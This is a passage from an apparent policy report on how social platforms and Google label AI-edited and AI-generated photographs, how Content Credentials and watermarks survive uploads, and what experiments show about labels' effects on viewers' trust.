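On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its AI disclosure requirement to realistic still images. The test is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026) reported that creators who don't comply will lose reach on Facebook and Instagram. Their followers can still see an unlabelled picture, but Meta won't recommend it to anyone else until the creator adds a label or wins a review. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains that accounts that keep posting unlabelled AI content can lose recommendations altogether.

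Meta exempts minor edits and gives beauty filters, background blur and colour correction as examples. The sandcastle is a bigger change than any of these but much smaller than an invented scene, so the owner has to guess whether it is exempt. Treating all beauty filters as minor is also odd, because a filter can change the shape of someone's face, and the European Commission's guidelines require a mark for substantial changes to a face.

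Instagram now shows a notice before someone posts a photograph if it finds signs of AI, and names the tool that left them if it can identify the tool. This could help people who don't know that an app used AI on their photograph. It is unclear whether Meta still puts the label for edited pictures in the menu under the new rule.

### What the upload tests found

Several testers have posted marked files and counted how many the platforms labelled. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools.

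Reporters posted one clip made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight stripped the clip's Content Credentials. Only YouTube showed any disclosure, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

Indicator repeated its audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether an image or video was labelled also depended on which device the tester uploaded it from, and users could hardly be expected to know that.

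Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a more recent test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them from new accounts, and checked for labels after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok ten and X seven, while YouTube labelled five of the eight videos it received. Together, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description.

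TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, although both had Content Credentials, which TikTok says it reads. The rise in Instagram's labelling rate from 14 to 82 per cent may be a real improvement, but the two tests used different AI tools, and 17 files are too few to give a reliable rate.

All four tests used wholly AI-generated media, not photographs edited on a phone. Edited photographs would probably be labelled less often, at least on Instagram and YouTube, whose rules favour labelling content made entirely by AI.

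#### Which marks survived

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still identify files from their own companies. This suggests that the invisible watermarks survived, as Gowal and colleagues intended for SynthID. The evidence for still images comes only from TikTok and X, because Instagram let the researchers download videos but not pictures.

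A post can keep its label after the photograph loses its metadata, because a platform can read the credentials during the upload, label the post and then discard them. A platform can also read the credentials and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only for internal purposes.

X's label belongs to the post on X, so if someone downloads the beach picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform probably gets neither the label nor the metadata. TikTok handles this better. In the September test, it consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloadable files, including as Content Credentials. Screenshots also lose the credentials, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, because they copy only what is on the screen.

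### In a search result

Google Search can tell an edited photograph from a wholly AI-generated one if the website hosting it has kept the photograph's IPTC code. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Now Supports Labeling AI Generated Or Manipulated Images* quotes Google's documentation, which lists a separate code for pictures that combine AI-generated material with other media, as inpainting does. It is unclear from the documentation whether Google shows this information to people searching.

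Websites can display the digital source type code themselves. The developers of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, have added support for extracting it and showing it with a file's other metadata, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *We should extract Iptc4xmpExt:DigitalSourceType from image metadata*.

The table follows the beach picture through each step. The column for printed words applies to a similar picture from a Samsung phone.

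| Step | Printed words | Metadata | SynthID watermark | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Messages | Remain | May arrive intact | Should survive | "Edited with AI tools", after opening the details |
| Instagram | Remain unless cropped | Instagram reads it but probably doesn't keep it | Probably survives; tested only on videos | Possibly "AI info" in the post's menu |
| Download from X, posted again | Remain unless cropped | Mostly gone | Survived in the test | Possibly nothing |
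| Google image search | Remain unless cropped | Depends on the website | Probably survives | Unknown for edited pictures |

### Trivial edits with labels, serious ones without

Platforms still make the mistake they made with the speck in Photoshop. Gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (September 2026) reported complaints that Canva's background remover, an ordinary editing tool, was triggering Instagram's label. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) also reported that Instagram was labelling real photographs and leaving synthetic pictures unlabelled.

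Platforms also leave some AI-generated content unlabelled, and it can reach many people. The Oversight Board examined a fake, AI-generated war video on Facebook that had more than 700,000 views. Six users had reported it, but Meta reviewed none of the reports and later told the Board that the post didn't need an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 400 posts by searching for subjects such as war, floods and politicians. They found 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label.

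These were mostly generated scenes, but a heavily edited photograph can go unlabelled in the same way. If its metadata is missing and the uploader doesn't disclose the edit, the platform can rely only on its detector, and detectors are poor at catching small edits.

When platforms rely on detectors, a stricter trigger spares photographers from labels on trivial edits but leaves more serious edits unlabelled for viewers. This trade-off is weaker with metadata, because the two mistakes have different causes. Removing a speck earns a label because the platform responds to the use of a generative tool and ignores how much the tool changed. C2PA's optional record of the edited region would help with that, although a small edit can still be important. A serious edit goes unlabelled because the metadata has disappeared, and a platform could often recover the evidence that a generative tool was used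 by checking for a watermark.

Meta's December rule makes wrong labels more harmful to photographers. Until now, the main harm was an embarrassing notice, but if Instagram now mistakes a genuine photograph for undeclared AI content, it will stop recommending the picture. Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). But a review that takes a few days is not much use for a news photograph.

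### One label for a detailed record

A phone can record that a camera captured a picture, that the owner cropped it, and that a particular AI tool then changed part of it. A platform usually reduces this record to a label of a couple of words.

In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít gives a hypothetical example of someone whose photograph is labelled although they edited nothing. They post a picture of a concert taken in poor light, and by the next morning it has an "AI info" label and a commenter is asking whether it is still a photograph. Vít also reports that ordinary Pixel photographs can get a label on X for content made with the help of AI. The phone may have recorded only that it merged several frames, which IPTC's codes were designed to distinguish from generative editing. X loses that distinction if it treats both as AI.

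Meta distinguishes only between pictures that AI created and pictures that AI modified, and it uses the distinction mainly to decide where to put the label. The sandcastle and the speck are both modifications, so both labels go in the menu. Instagram and TikTok let viewers see whether the creator or the platform added the label, but not what AI did to the picture.

Even in the limited space on a post, a platform could replace "AI info" with "AI removed an object", which is only two words longer. Instagram already uses a new notice to show uploaders which tool left the signal, when it can identify the tool. The labels that X is testing would go further than "AI info" or Instagram's notice if they describe the edit to everyone.

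Platforms also fail to show evidence that a photograph is unedited. Instagram has introduced a "camera capture" label, but for now it covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera, KBY Technologies reports. An unedited Pixel photograph can arrive with a valid signature and a record of its capture, but to viewers it will look the same as an edited one that has lost its metadata.

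## How labels change what viewers believe

Even when a label survives sharing, viewers may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Supporters of labelling AI edits expect viewers to treat labelled pictures with more care and judge unlabelled ones as before. Critics expect viewers to assume that any fake would have been labelled, and so to trust unlabelled pictures too much. They also expect viewers to disbelieve honest pictures that carry a label.

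Experiments give both sides some support, but most of the effects are small. Nearly all the experiments used wholly generated pictures, so they provide only indirect evidence about photographs edited on a phone.

### The implied truth effect in news headlines

The worry about unlabelled pictures comes from research on fake news. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began tagging some false headlines as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Readers couldn't tell whether an untagged headline had passed a check or had never been checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how readers interpreted the missing tag.

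In one mathematical model, a reader follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The reader starts by estimating how likely a headline is to be true, how often fact-checkers check headlines, and how often they get them wrong. Whatever those estimates are, the reader believes tagged headlines less and untagged ones more, so some extra trust in untagged headlines is rational.

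The researchers then asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw tags on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 on average in the group without tags. In the other group, tagged headlines scored 0.187 and untagged false ones 0.229. Untagged headlines, true and false together, gained about a third as much as tagged headlines lost. When the researchers asked some of the second group what a missing tag meant, 21.5 per cent said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

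In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, three quarters of the false headlines carried a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Among people who saw stamps, the figure was lower for stamped headlines, at 16.1 per cent, but higher for unstamped false ones, at 36.2 per cent.

When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, because a missing stamp now meant only that nobody had checked the headline.

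That result is the best experimental support for Google's plan to attach a record to every photograph instead of labelling only AI edits. But a "TRUE" stamp marks a claim as accurate, while "Media captured with a camera" identifies only a picture's origin. The extra stamps also made people slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than they would have been with no stamps at all. If viewers reacted to photographs in the same way, they would trust genuine pictures from older phones less just because those pictures had no record.

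### The research behind Google's claim

Lynch and Hanna cite a chapter of an earlier Google report to support their claim that users "falsely believe" unlabelled content is not AI. They call this the implied truth effect, a term from the headline experiments, which tested warnings about falsehood rather than labels about AI.

Google has also studied its own users, and the findings influenced how prominent it made its labels, according to *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* from Partnership on AI, an organisation that works with companies, academics and civil society groups on AI policy. Google was weighing the labels' effect on how users judge unlabelled content against the "liar's dividend", the ease with which dishonest people can dismiss genuine pictures as fake once fakes are common. The description includes no sample size or measured effect, so it doesn't show how many users misjudge unlabelled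 content.

Google's practical conclusion was more moderate than Lynch and Hanna's sentence. According to Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, but warns that labelling content only as "AI or not" can sometimes make it harder to judge whether the content is trustworthy.

Lynch and Hanna's wording overstates the published evidence. Even in the headline experiment, only about a fifth of those asked said outright that a missing tag meant the content had been verified, and the average rating barely changed.

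### The same effect with images

In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the effect on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered, mostly with AI. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label on three of those six generated or altered pictures, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone rated whether the event in the picture had really taken place.

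Both labels lowered the rating by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied). The rating of unlabelled pictures rose by about 2 points, or 0.057 standard deviations. The implied effect therefore occurred with images too, but was about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect.

A 2-point rise may even have been too small. Half of the pictures in the control group were AI pictures, but without the three labelled ones, only three of the remaining nine were. Someone who knew these numbers should have trusted the unlabelled posts much more. Participants couldn't have known them, and their ratings weren't probabilities, so the comparison is rough. Still, they did not come close to treating a missing label as proof that a picture was real.

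The rise was also clear only for the genuine photographs, at 2.4 points. The 1.1-point rise for unlabelled AI pictures could have been chance. If that difference is real, the labels mostly raised trust in pictures that deserved it, but Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to establish the difference.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect. After seeing labelled AI images, people were more inclined to think a person had made a later, unlabelled one, but they also became more suspicious in general, and the two reactions nearly cancelled out.

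### How much trust an unlabelled picture deserves

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are altered, half of the altered ones are labelled, and no unaltered picture is labelled. Then 150 of the 850 unlabelled pictures, or about 18 per cent, are altered.

Without any labels, a viewer should put the chance that a picture has been altered at 30 per cent. Once labels are in use, the chance falls to 18 per cent for an unlabelled picture, so it is reasonable to trust such a picture somewhat more, but not completely.

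If a proportion *p* of pictures are altered and a proportion *c* of the altered pictures have labels, the altered share of the unlabelled pictures is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). The table keeps *p* at 30 per cent.

| Altered pictures that have a label | Unlabelled pictures that are altered |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A quarter | 24% |
| Half | 18% |
| Nine tenths | 4% |
| All | 0% |

How much viewers should trust what they see depends heavily on how complete the labelling is. Viewers rarely know how complete it is, and it varied widely in the upload tests.

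The calculation also treats all alterations alike, although people who mean to deceive are the most likely to avoid a label. Suppose that 30 of the 300 altered pictures are meant to deceive and that none of those 30 has a label. They make up 3 per cent of all 1,000 pictures but 3.5 per cent of the 850 unlabelled ones. A missing label would then make it less likely that someone had altered the picture but slightly more likely that someone was using it to deceive, so it wouldn't reassure a picture editor looking for forgeries.

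### How a picture was made and whether it is true

An AI label describes how someone made a picture, but viewers often want to know whether what the picture appears to show is true. AI sharpening may leave every letter correct in a photograph of a street sign. An unedited photograph of a flood from five years ago is misleading if someone posts it as yesterday's news.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that signed records have the same limit. Google lists other questions viewers need to ask, such as whether a picture appears in its proper context and what the person sharing it stands to gain.

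Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether viewers distinguish how an image was made from whether the claim shown with it is true. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 news-style posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For another group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each post's claim.

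Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI images, which is what they are meant to do. People rejected 84.9 per cent of these claims when the image had a label, and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were less likely than the control group to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against the control group's 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing.

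Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true. Extra trust in genuine photographs was harmless in the German study because the photographs showed real events. If someone attaches a false caption to a genuine photograph, the same trust makes viewers more likely to believe the caption.

The experiment's instructions may have encouraged the shortcut. They described the task as identifying posts with false claims, so people had reason to treat a prominent label as a clue to which claims were false. The researchers also wrote true captions for some AI images themselves because they couldn't find enough real examples.

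Other studies disagree about whether labels affect belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labels made people less likely to believe and share posts, even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed people's views of who or what had made the images, including images that AI had not made, but did not affect whether people thought the images were truthful. The reason for the difference is unclear.

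### "Edited" and "generated"

For phone photographs, it matters whether viewers react more mildly to the label "edited" than to "generated". The most direct evidence comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. In the second, each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image. Some posts had a label describing the image as "edited or digitally altered" or as "generated using artificial intelligence". Some had a warning that it "could mislead people", alone or with one of those descriptions.

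The table gives the average effect of each phrase in standard deviations. A negative number means less belief.

| Wording | Belief in the post's claim | Credibility of the image |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| "Could mislead people" | −0.14 | −0.11 |

In the experiment, the label "edited" reduced an image's credibility as much as "generated" did. If someone has only removed a litter bin from a photograph, the milder and more accurate label may therefore not stop viewers from doubting the whole picture. However, every image in the experiment was an AI-generated fake, so "edited" never described a real photograph with a small change, and the label didn't mention AI. Viewers might be more forgiving of an ordinary beach photograph labelled "Edited with AI tools".

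Stronger wording sometimes has a larger effect. In the first experiment, a label describing an image as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as the AI label. In the German study, "Misleading" was no more effective than "AI-generated", possibly because the smaller text under both labels mentioned AI.

Wittenberg and colleagues also found that simply describing a post's image as AI-generated did little to change whether people said they would share or like the post. This makes the label weak as a warning about disinformation, but it suits someone who has tidied up a holiday picture and doesn't want the label to put people off.

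Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people before their survey, and the participants didn't agree on which edits need a label either. A few thought minor changes such as filters needed none, since people had used filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because even a subtle change can alter a picture's meaning and nobody can easily measure by how much. Some suggested separate labels such as "enhanced with AI" and "edited with AI", though one participant wondered whether that would make the system too complex.

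#### Photographs with small edits

The experiments include very few photographs with small edits. Pawelczyk and colleagues used one picture of the climate activist Greta Thunberg in which someone had replaced the words "Free Palestine" on a sign with an insult to Israel. The edit covers little of the picture but reverses how a viewer would judge her. The researchers acknowledge that someone might have made the edit with conventional software, and that the label "Misleading" would describe it better than "AI-generated". One picture is not enough to show how people react to labels on such edits.

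The user study in *Unspectacular Feed* included partly AI-generated pictures, but these showed scenes of conflict, and viewers are likely to be warier of those than of a friend's snapshot.

None of these experiments tested a label on a typical phone edit, such as a removed passer-by, or on detail added by a camera's zoom. A good test would show people the same lightly edited photograph labelled "AI info", "Edited with AI tools" or "AI removed an object", then ask what they thought had changed and what in the picture they still believed.

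### Whether people notice and understand the record

The experiments put labels where participants would almost certainly see them, often after explaining what the labels meant. On real platforms, people rarely look beyond the label, as Meta's figures for "AI info" showed.

Most people in the focus groups said AI labels had played no significant part in their online lives, and some had never heard of them. Few thought of metadata as a way to identify AI images. After the researchers explained it, many preferred it to detectors and to relying on users' honesty, but some were surprised at how easily anyone can remove it.

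In the survey, 75.7 per cent of respondents who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, but many doubted their accuracy. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3 per cent said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 48.9 per cent thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have prompted these answers. Even so, the answers suggest that many viewers don't expect labelling to be complete, which may be one reason the implied effect is small.

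*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared basic, moderate and very detailed labels on AI-generated images with 105 participants. Participants considered the detailed labels more transparent but were no more or less likely to engage with the images. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants Google Photos to show which tool the owner used and where, though people can find a label transparent and still misunderstand it.

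Viewers may confuse the credibility of a photograph's Content Credentials with the credibility of the picture itself. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which people made this mistake with similar provenance displays. Someone who makes it could take an intact signature as proof that a staged scene was real, or a broken one as proof that a genuine photograph was fake.

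In February, Young and colleagues noted that there was still no guidance on how the security level behind a signature should affect what viewers see. They considered such guidance critical for avoiding misplaced trust. Without it, an app could display a record from a poorly protected device the same way as one from a well-protected phone.

Forstner, Lysova and colleagues have tested C2PA labels on pictures in news articles. One design borrows from the Nutri-Score on food packaging and gives a letter grade for trustworthiness. A grade is quick to read, but viewers could easily take it as a rating of the story, and a picture with a flawless provenance record may still have a false caption.
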